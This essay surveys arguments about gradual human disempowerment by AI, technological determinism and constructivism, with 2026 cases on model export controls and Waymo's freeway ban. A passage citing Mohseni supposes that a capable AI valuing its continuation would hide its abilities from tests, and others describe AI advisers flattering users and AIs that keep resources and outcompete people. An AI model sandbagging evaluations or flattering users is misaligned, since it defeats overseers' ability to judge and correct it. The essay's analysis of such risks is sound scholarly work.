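If everyone had a capable and truthful AI adviser, people might see a gradual loss of control coming and organise against it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people often are. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment much faster than people can, so they would either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar kind of disaster.

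A commenter in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI doesn't make a foolish person wise by satisfying her preferences. If she would rather not hear that her company or her country is heading for trouble, an AI adviser can satisfy her by dropping the subject. Another commenter thought it would be enough if some people listened to such warnings, because they would keep their share of influence and could help the others. But human control might shrink a hundredfold if only 1% listened, and that commenter conceded that people differ in how much this would upset them.

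It also matters whom the adviser is aligned with. A large company or a government will probably have built it, and a contributor to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that developers may be deceiving themselves about who "we" are when they talk of AI aligned with us. Separately, Mohseni argues that an AI that leaves resources for people has less to expand with than one that keeps everything. If the first kind leaves a fifth of its resources, penalties must take at least a fifth from the second kind on average to offset this advantage. Catching 30% of the AIs that keep everything and taking half of what they have would remove only 15% on average, so they would still spread.

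*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the best version of the argument, and it describes the most plausible route to everyone losing influence. In its scenario, about twenty companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. They come to see it as broad-minded to let an AI spend resources on its own projects, even worthless ones. Some people still want the truth, but they launch fewer AI companies and become a shrinking minority.

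This argument depends on changes in what people want. People who are no longer needed lose power to the owners of the machines, but that doesn't explain why the owners would give up control too. Media ecology offers an explanation, since owners also use media, which could change what they want. The evidence is thin, because researchers have mostly measured shifts in opinion over a single session. If such changes do happen, the tool framing will struggle to describe them, because someone who judges a product by whether it serves the user's purpose would find no fault with one that changed the purpose and then served it well.

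### Whether the losses would spread

The fourth premise matters because most reassurances about one part of society rely on another part. People say the state will redistribute the money, voters will control the state, and a free culture will keep voters informed. Kulveit and colleagues expect all three safeguards to weaken for the same reason. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, which will let them replace more workers. States may use AI to influence what people read and believe, which makes opposition harder to organise. Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone.

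Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, although societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the weavers did. Jedlička can imagine open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has displaced. Such a conflict might begin well before AI could do everyone's job, because people act on what they expect. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

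This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But the Writers Guild could put pressure on the studios by striking because the studios needed writers, and people whose work nobody needs would not have that leverage. Jedlička's best examples come from times when workers still had it, so they are most relevant to the next few years. People can commit sabotage even if nobody needs their work, and Mohseni's model includes it in the damage people can do. But Kulveit and colleagues think that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

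An analyst using the tool framing could record each link in this chain, such as a lobbying budget or a censorship program, as somebody's use of a tool. But the premise is about the links' combined effect, and to describe that, the analyst would need the category of systemic risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor reserve for such cases.

### Why it might be impossible to go back

Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI alone isn't enough, because a country that can't run its hospitals without AI may still be able to change suppliers, rewrite the rules or train more doctors.

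*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for working on coups now, because a slow loss of control would give people time to respond, and they will understand the problem much better once it has started, while a coup would allow no such delay. But people would be losing the power to respond during the same years in which they were learning what to do, just as a union would lose the leverage to strike if it waited for conclusive proof that its members were unnecessary.

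Mohseni treats this as a problem of making credible promises. People can still halt the move to more independent AI, and they will do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Both sides might gain by continuing if the AI, or its owners, could promise good terms in advance, but the party making the promise may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore wants such commitments made early. He also warns against halting AI just because tests show it to be very capable, since any capable AI that valued continuing would then have a reason to hide its ability, even if it meant people no harm. He wants governments to monitor how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from people, which, unlike most proposals in this debate, is something officials could start measuring now.

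Of the five premises, irreversibility is the hardest to reconcile with the tool framing, because people are supposed to be able to stop using a tool. Programmers call compilers tools even though they can't give them up, but they still decide what to build, which people could no longer do under the fifth premise.

### Earlier accounts of slow or structural harm

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes AI that becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. It might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Society neglects aims that are hard to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it towards them. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". His argument relies more on AI pursuing the wrong goal than that of Kulveit and colleagues, though they too expect institutions to drift towards measures of success that don't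 match what is good for people.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management and trade more and more with each other, until they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No particular company is to blame, because if one stopped, others would take over its part. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out its steps. People in his scenario are no longer needed, much as in the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

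Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a more general category, structural risk, which comes from the situation a technology creates and the incentives it gives people. Analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and GovAI's summary of the article gives nuclear deterrence as a case that fits neither. Suppose a navy builds AI that can find enemy submarines. The system works perfectly and the navy uses it lawfully, but its rival becomes readier to fire first because it fears losing the submarines that guarantee its ability to retaliate. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later guide to the idea, links structural risk to Critch's process. Gradual loss of control is one structural risk among many, and most of the others would leave people in charge, though the world might be more dangerous.

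Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), is the closest to Kulveit's in pace. As Jedlička summarises it, smaller harms from manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up until society is so fragile that a chain of shocks makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, much as McLuhan used Russell's bath. But the society she describes breaks down, whereas the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe might run more efficiently every year. Frauds, blackouts and bank failures could warn people of the danger Kasirzadeh describes, while economic figures might look excellent throughout the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

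## Technological determinism: is the path of AI already fixed?

A warning that society is losing control is useful only if people can still change course. Technological determinists doubt that they can, at least when a technology makes its adopters richer or better armed than their rivals. But writers use "technological determinism" for several different claims, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

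### Several claims with one name

The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, separated two of these claims. He asked whether technology has to develop in a particular order, and whether a given technology forces a particular kind of society on the people who use it. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist.

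Heilbroner thought technologies develop in a roughly fixed order. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy because a useful one requires large, accurately shaped iron cylinders. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner also pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead, and that scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He said this evidence made his view plausible but fell well short of proof.

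Heilbroner was more cautious about how technology shapes society. Factories need people who work in one place at fixed hours, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machines without capitalists, so Heilbroner suggested that Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He expected computers to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat" under either system. Similarly, someone could believe that cheap computing was bound to lead to chatbots, but that law and politics decide who profits from them.

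In *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three kinds of claim. Normative accounts hold that technology seems to run by itself because people have let efficiency override their other values, as when a hospital's managers choose an AI system by comparing only cost per patient. Nomological accounts hold that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. Unintended-consequences accounts hold that technology has effects nobody foresaw or controls, such as handwritten cover letters losing their value on Freelancer.com. Bimber thought only the nomological claim should be called "technological determinism". The hospital's managers could change their minds, and an unforeseen effect may still have been avoidable.

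Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), is more generous and treats determinism as a family of claims that differ on how far technology develops independently of people's choices and how strongly it shapes society. He observes that critics mostly use the term to dismiss opponents, although the moderate versions may well be true.

### How competition narrows the choices

Dafoe also proposes a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. It relies on competitive selection, in which firms or states that adopt a more effective technology displace those that do not. People try many machines and ways of organising work, for all sorts of reasons. When one makes a firm more profitable or a state better armed, rivals have to copy it or risk losing customers or wars. Eventually the survivors resemble one another, although nobody planned this and each was free to choose differently.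 A machine usually spreads together with the arrangements that make it effective, as railways did with timetables.

Japan's history shows how military competition drives technological change and what can happen without it. From the 1630s, its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, and with few wars to fight, the country let its gunmaking stagnate. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, a new government had introduced conscription, railways and modern factories. A historian who studied only the seventeenth century would see a society choosing its technology, but that choice lasted only as long as stronger states stayed away.

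Dafoe similarly thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right, because determinism fits large scales better and constructivism fits small ones. Someone who studies Freelancer.com closely will find many choices, including which customers got the letter-writing button. Someone who compares hiring across many countries over 20 years may find applicants using AI almost everywhere, whatever any one website decided. Dafoe regards his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also allows for other pressures, including the ones constructivists study.

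The mechanism leaves room for choice wherever competition is weak. A monopoly can delay adopting a new machine for years, and rivals can agree on limits if each can check that the others keep them. Selection also takes longer when an advantage is small or slow to appear.

### The case for inevitable automation

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that no one can choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival.

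1. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them.
2. Societies with similar problems reach similar solutions, because there is often only one efficient solution.
3. Societies cannot permanently give up a technology that brings quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces workers is such a technology.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines will eventually do virtually every job, and that people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do so. This is a nomological claim in Bimber's sense, but their claim that the advantages of automation are irresistible relies on competition, much as Dafoe's mechanism does.

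### Simultaneous inventions and unused wheels

The essay supports its claim about inventions with two examples. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult separately discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The essay then applies the idea to GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available.

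These cases are good evidence that one inventor's absence seldom matters, but weaker evidence that a society's choices don't matter, because rival inventors often respond to the same demand. Bell and Gray lived in a country with a large telegraph industry, and both had been trying to send several messages down one wire. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented and didn't.

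In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago argues that AI arrived sooner because of decisions that made little commercial sense. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom, although Drago says most people at the company didn't expect it to succeed. Somebody else would probably have built similar systems, but perhaps much later. Kevin Kelly, who made an earlier case for inevitability in *Progression of the Inevitable*, also concedes that the details could have been different. He thinks others would have discovered natural selection if Darwin and Wallace had died young, but with different arguments and evidence.

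Barnett and colleagues argue that societies converge by comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish who reached them in 1519. Both had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and professional armies, despite more than 10,000 years of separation. They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling carts, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

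The wheel is a good counterexample to the idea that useful inventions spread through a society as soon as someone thinks of them. The idea would predict very little if a defender could answer that the Aztecs had a different problem from the Spanish because carts were less useful on steep paths without oxen. Almost any difference between two societies could then count as a difference in their problems.

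The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which began in 1519, supports determinism better than the street grids do. Spanish steel, horses and guns helped destroy the Aztec state within about two years, though smallpox and the Spaniards' many local allies may have mattered more. The conquest was a brutal case of competitive selection. It suggests that technology matters most where it decides who survives, so a tool like the wheelbarrow, which would hardly have saved the Aztecs, matters less.

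Research on innovation also suggests that a problem often has more than one efficient solution. *Technological inevitability* (2008), an essay on the history of technology, argues that other institutions would have served the American grain trade roughly as well as Chicago's grain elevators and futures market. It adds that engineers could have turned the basic discoveries about electricity into several kinds of power system.

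Clancy reviews a large body of such research in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* Inventors combine existing ideas, and so many combinations are possible that they try only a small fraction. An option that gets ahead early, often by luck, then attracts more money and improvement. On the other hand, only a few combinations may be useful, and people can discover the same facts of nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that policy can probably greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually.

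If Clancy is right, Barnett and colleagues are wrong that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, no matter what choices it makes. But they could still be right that machines able to do most human work will arrive.

### Giving up a technology that has no substitute

The argument depends mainly on its premise about restraint. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but say this was easy because coal and gas could replace them. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. The essay adds that Britain failed to stop its industrial machinery from spreading in the early nineteenth century, and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

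Its other historical example is weaker. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. However, they were trying to control what people printed, not to give up printing. France and Spain also remained largely Catholic, though censorship was not the only reason.

Nuclear weapons support the premise only at the largest scale. Humanity did build them, but only nine countries have them, though many others could build them. South Africa made several and then dismantled them. Some countries' restraint depends partly on the protection of an ally's weapons. Even so, a determinist who looked only at the world as a whole would miss most of what arms control has achieved.

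Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time, nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while it was still uneconomic, and manufacturers learned to make it cheaply. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on whether somebody paid to develop one, so Barnett and colleagues can't treat AI's lack of a substitute as fixed. But solar power succeeded by becoming a cheaper way to supply the same electricity. AI that assists people would have to compete just as well with AI that replaces them, or governments would have to keep paying for it.

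Drago also calls the essay unfalsifiable. If a society goes without some technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that not enough time has passed. They say something like this about human cloning, arguing that it would take decades or even centuries to give a country an edge, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

The charge of determinism fits the essay's opening better than its later argument. The opening says that barriers can only delay a technology, without saying how long a delay would have to last to count as a refusal. The later, narrower claim, about quick and overwhelming advantages, can be tested. A counterexample would be a technology whose advantages experts agreed on beforehand, but which a group of competing states did without for several generations. Judging the advantages afterwards, by whether people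 adopted the technology, would make the claim true by definition.

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a different objection in an online reply. He thinks the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. Humanity isn't well coordinated now, but a civilisation that could form and carry out intentions could choose among technologies. Kulveit expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines that make human work worthless.

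Heilbroner had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thought technology seemed to drive history mainly in a particular period, when markets had unleashed technical change and governments had only rudimentary means of guiding it. On this view, even if determinism is true now, it could stop being true.

The main difficulty for Kulveit's argument is time. One reader replied that the change he hopes for might take a century or more, while the problem could arrive within decades. Past successes are only somewhat reassuring. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is among the best examples of states acting together, but industry could develop substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. Kulveit's objection defeats the claim that no future society could steer its technology, but it doesn't show that the present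 one will learn to do so soon enough.

### Must machines replace workers completely?

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate why they expect machines to replace workers rather than assist them. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A thousand robots that need no help can clean a thousand rooms at once without any people. The essay extends this reasoning to virtually every job and adds that any country that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind.

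The example is convincing for cleaning, where the customer wants a clean room and doesn't mind who cleans it. It works less well where the customer is partly paying for a person. In the discussion of Kulveit's reply, Barnett himself mentioned childcare as work for which people might still prefer humans. Governments can also require a human judge or doctor, even if a machine could do the job. Such exceptions may employ too few people to preserve the economy as it is, but they mean that whether "virtually all" jobs are automated depends on preferences and laws as well as engineering.

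Drago thinks AI that assists people could remain competitive for a long time. It has more potential customers than AI that companies buy to replace staff, so its makers could improve it faster and cut its price, as solar manufacturers did. He also suggests that narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could provide scientific benefits without a general substitute for workers. He admits this is speculative. His argument about customers also weakens if automation reaches many of them first, because people without wages can't buy much, so he wants developers to start now.

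How fast a country would fall behind matters as well. Suppose one country automates fully and grows by 10% a year, while its neighbour keeps people in most jobs and grows by 3%. If their economies start at the same size, the first will be nearly twice as large as the second after ten years and almost four times as large after twenty. A company that far behind its competitor would probably go bankrupt, but a country might survive, since many poor countries have kept their independence beside much richer ones for generations. The danger would be greater if the richer country spent its wealth on weapons.

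Competitive selection may therefore act much faster on firms than on states. A government that wanted to keep people in work could tax or restrict the machines and protect its companies from foreign competition. Its citizens would be considerably poorer than their neighbours and might in time vote to change the policy, but the government would still have a choice.

### Who gains if people believe it

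The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company would benefit if talented people thought its goal was inevitable, since they might feel less responsible for helping to reach it. Drago compares this attitude to Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, and notes that Calvin still preached to convert people. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his reply recommends AI models that each serve one person, and he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such models.

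Neither interest determines whether the argument is sound, and Barnett had publicly defended similar views before the company existed. It is also consistent to work toward something one considers inevitable, because the essay says that people can still affect when it happens.

The weakest step in the argument is from "inevitable" to "the sooner the better". Even if full automation is certain to come, a society could be better or worse prepared for it. Barnett and colleagues therefore need a separate argument for speed, and theirs is that they expect automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. This is a serious reason, since people who die during a delay can't benefit from a cure that comes after it. But they don't estimate how many lives would be lost in a year's delay, or compare that loss with what people could do to prepare in that year.

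Barnett's own forecasts suggest that preparation is important. In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, he guessed there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. He expects most people to live on investments, welfare and other income instead. Whether they have that income may depend on laws their country passes beforehand, while people still have some of the influence that gradual loss of control would take from them. Barnett worries less about that loss than Kulveit does. He objects to AI seizing power by force, but in the same online discussion he said that a peaceful transfer through law and trade would probably be good, or at least neutral. Readers who disagree with him about a peaceful transfer have less reason to share his hurry.

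The belief that nobody can steer a technology may also help make it true that nobody does. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see some technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and how this works against democratic control. Voters who think AI is unstoppable will ask for help adapting to it, and politicians will have little reason to offer them anything else.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

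In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could interrupt access to AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

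The order was an export control. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, and calls the step unprecedented. The government withdrew the requirement on 30 June. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

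Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this. They say that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology but can't forgo it, and this was a delay of 19 days. The order restricted access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to develop others. It also applied to only one company in one country. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published before the controls ended, warned that limits on American releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Dafoe's mechanism depends on this kind of pressure. A permanent ban would have faced it every month, particularly if, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

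But the models may have changed by the time they returned. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), however, says it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the safeguards did help persuade them, the government changed the product that customers received rather than stopping or merely postponing the technology. The image of a stream and its barriers leaves out that possibility.

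The episode also affected other releases. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that by early August officials had reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models but declined to publish it, and describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Secret rules are a poor form of public control because outsiders can't tell whether they reduce any danger. Still, the government had no routine way to delay a model in May and was building one by August, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can only watch AI develop.

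### What determinism shows about risk, and what it hides

Determinism draws attention to pressure that no single developer controls. If one company stops, others take its place, as in Critch's scenario of automated companies. An AI company that refuses to sell products that replace workers may also lose the investors and customers that made its refusal matter. An analyst would have to ask what happens to a company or country that holds back, and whether any agreement could protect it.

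A determinist can use either framing. Someone who is sure that hospitals will buy software to schedule nurses can treat it as a tool and check whether each program works, or treat it as an environment and study what happens to a hospital that refuses it and to nurses whose managers have forgotten how to plan a week without it. Barnett and colleagues mix framings. They contrast "mere AI tools" with agents that replace workers, but they expect the agents to prevail because of the competition that surrounds every company.

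Determinism tends to hide how much can vary even if the outcome is fixed. The order of development can vary. Drago notes that nobody needs bigger arrows before making bigger shields, so developers could work on defences against cyberattacks before they release AI that is better at attacking. Design can vary too, since two systems that do the same job can differ in who owns them, who can inspect them and whether people can switch them off.

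Delay may matter more than anything else to people living through the change, even if it looks pointless to someone who considers only where the path ends. China kept the secret of making silk from spreading west for centuries, and generations of its merchants lived off the monopoly before it ended. A ten-year delay in full automation would be far shorter, but it would give a parliament two or three terms to decide who should own the machines. The time would be wasted if the parliament did nothing with it, and some patients would die waiting for cures.

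## Social constructivism: who shapes AI, and for whom?

A parliament that wanted to decide who should own the machines would first need to know who already makes such decisions. Social constructivists study this question, and they argue that social groups play the deciding role in shaping technology. They look for evidence in the years before anyone knew which design would win, and their best-known case is the bicycle.

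### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, wanted to explain successful and failed machines in the same way. They borrowed the idea from sociologists of science, who had begun to explain both true and false scientific beliefs by studying how scientists came to agree. In the 1880s the penny-farthing, with its very large front wheel, had several serious rivals, but someone who starts from the modern bicycle will see a single line of progress leading to it. Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a lower front wheel and a chain driving the back one, now looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, yet it failed commercially, while manufacturers did sell some of the designs that now look like dead ends.

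The method begins by identifying the relevant social groups, whose members share one understanding of the machine. The penny-farthing's riders were "young men of means and nerve", who mostly used it for sport. By convention, women could ride only tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday. Anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels, also count as a relevant group, although they did not intend to buy a bicycle.

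The next step is to show interpretive flexibility, meaning that one machine can be different things to different groups. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts that some people saw the penny-farthing as a macho machine and others saw it as a dangerous one. Pinch and Bijker say that something is a problem only if some group considers it one, and that the solution need not be technical. A woman in a skirt could hardly ride a high wheeler, but manufacturers could lower the machine, or people could come to accept women in trousers.

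The last step is closure, when the groups stop arguing and the design settles. A manufacturer can try to bring this about by announcing that the problem no longer exists. An advertisement for the Facile, a modified penny-farthing, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. A solution can also win acceptance by solving a different problem. Dunlop promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't consider a problem, and most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity. The cyclists accepted it for its speed, after a bicycle with air tyres outpaced all its rivals on the racing track. By 1898 everyone took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a diamond frame, a rear chain and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat its invention as a 19-year process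 rather than a single event.

The tyre also shows the method's limits. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Brey describes a strong version of constructivism that rules out explaining a machine's success by its real properties. This is hard to maintain about the air tyre, because the racers would have kept laughing if it had been slow. Brey also describes a milder version, in which a machine's properties matter but social groups help to determine what they are. On that view, cyclists decided that speed was important and found out on the track which tyre was faster.

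### A robotaxi and its groups

Waymo's driverless taxis are a good AI product to try the method on because many people besides customers have to deal with them. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* advises looking for people who talk about a product in the same way. Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues its permits, have made statements about the cars. The other entries below are guesses that a researcher would have to check in interviews.

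| Group | What it takes the car to be | What it would call a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A driver that it can copy into every car it owns | Losing a permit or the public's trust |
| Passengers | A taxi without a stranger in it | A detour, or a car that stops and won't move |
| Taxi drivers | A competitor that needs no wages | Lower fares and fewer jobs |
| Road workers | Traffic that may ignore a closure | A car driving in where they are working |
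| Highway patrol | A vehicle that should obey officers | Having nobody at the wheel to stop |
| Department of Motor Vehicles | The responsibility of a permit holder | Repeated risks to the public |

These groups could all want robotaxis to be safe and still disagree about whether they are. Passengers might judge safety by how often the car crashes, while road workers would also care about how often it comes close to them. The groups may also need different solutions. Better software might satisfy the road workers, but it would make things worse for the taxi drivers, who might prefer a limit on the number of cars.

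### California takes Waymo off the freeways

In November 2026 one of these disagreements reached a regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November and announced this on 17 November. The restriction covered both Waymo's permit to offer rides and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

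Waymo emphasised that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that the cars had not hit anything. The department was concerned about what might happen next time, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Pinch and Bijker would say that what counted as a safe robotaxi was still open to interpretation. But only the department had the legal power to enforce its interpretation.

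The order limited where the car could go without requiring the company to redesign it. For a passenger crossing Los Angeles, where the car can go is a large part of what the product does. The order also affected service outside California, as Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time that year that the company had halted freeway rides over safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

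Within six days of an incident, a public body had therefore changed how a deployed AI system could operate. It could do so partly because Waymo needs a permit, controls its whole fleet and makes mistakes on public roads, where other people can film them. An office that drafts its letters with a chatbot needs no permit, and its mistakes happen out of public view. The department also decided a fairly narrow matter, without asking whether Californians wanted robotaxis or what should happen to taxi drivers. The order may even have made some journeys more dangerous, if the cars crash less often on freeways than the human drivers who replaced them. Still, the case is good evidence against the idea that once companies have released an AI system, the public can only adapt to it.

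### Decisions that look like weather

Constructivists object that calling AI an environment makes choices by owners, regulators and buyers look like conditions that simply exist. For example, the claim "AI has made cover letters worthless" leaves out Freelancer.com's decisions to sell its letter-writing button and not to show employers who had used it. The company could have reversed either decision.

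The historian Leo Marx argues in *Technology* (2010) that the word itself encourages the same mistake. For most of the nineteenth century, Americans spoke of machines or the "mechanic arts", and "technology" was a rare word for the study of them. Its modern meaning didn't become popular until the 1930s. By then, large systems had replaced the single machine as the typical invention. Besides locomotives, a railway needed track, a company with a great deal of capital, trained telegraphers, a standard gauge and national time zones. "Technology" could refer to all of this without indicating where the system ended. Leo Marx considers the word hazardous because people who use it tend to picture the locomotive and forget the company.

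One of his examples is the common statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and sent black farm workers to northern cities. The statement omits the landowners who bought the machines and no longer wanted the workers. He concludes, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." This is too strong, because a cause doesn't need intentions. A drought can start a migration, and so can a machine if the landowners would have kept their workers without it. Unlike a drought, though, each machine had an owner who could have been taxed or made to compensate the people who had to leave.

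Leo Marx also thinks that treating technology as the force behind history relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel more powerless. Raymond Williams similarly criticized McLuhan for neglecting ownership. But naming the owners doesn't always explain the outcome. Nobody chose to make handwritten letters less valuable, and an account of only Freelancer.com's decisions would leave out that change, which the environment framing describes well.

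#### Chips, data and access

A few companies control some stages of making AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Governments have used this concentration to restrict exports, which is much easier with a few companies than with hundreds.

Control of data is more scattered, but the people who produced the data seldom have much say over its use. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit agreed to give Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts. The users had written the posts for one another, without pay, and Reddit negotiated the price. A constructivist would ask why the law treated the posts as something the site could sell, and who would have gained if users had been entitled to a share.

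Access to finished models can depend on very few people. When the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers abroad lost access to both because of a dispute between one company and officials they had not elected. But anyone with enough computing power can run a freely downloadable model without asking its developer. Control of models is therefore looser than control of chips, and it also depends on what developers choose to release. Leo Marx recalls that Benjamin Franklin refused a patent on his stove because he had benefited from other people's inventions. Companies that let people download their models make a comparable choice, though often for commercial reasons.

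The philosopher Feenberg claims in *Democratic Rationalization* that corporate and military leaders, along with professions such as medicine and engineering, control far more of daily life than all government institutions combined. His examples include how cities grow and what people experience as employees, patients and consumers. The freeway order suggests that this claim is exaggerated where the law requires a permit. It is more plausible in offices, where a manager can require staff to use AI without consulting them or any public body.

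### Winner's objections

Langdon Winner, who accused people of sleepwalking into new technologies, criticised the constructivists in a 1991 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Brey summarises his criticism as four charges. Constructivists study how people make a technology but tend to disregard its later effects on people. They recognise the groups that helped to shape it but ignore those that others suppressed or shut out. They overlook causes deeper than the groups' disagreements, such as a society's culture. They also decline to judge whether the result was good.

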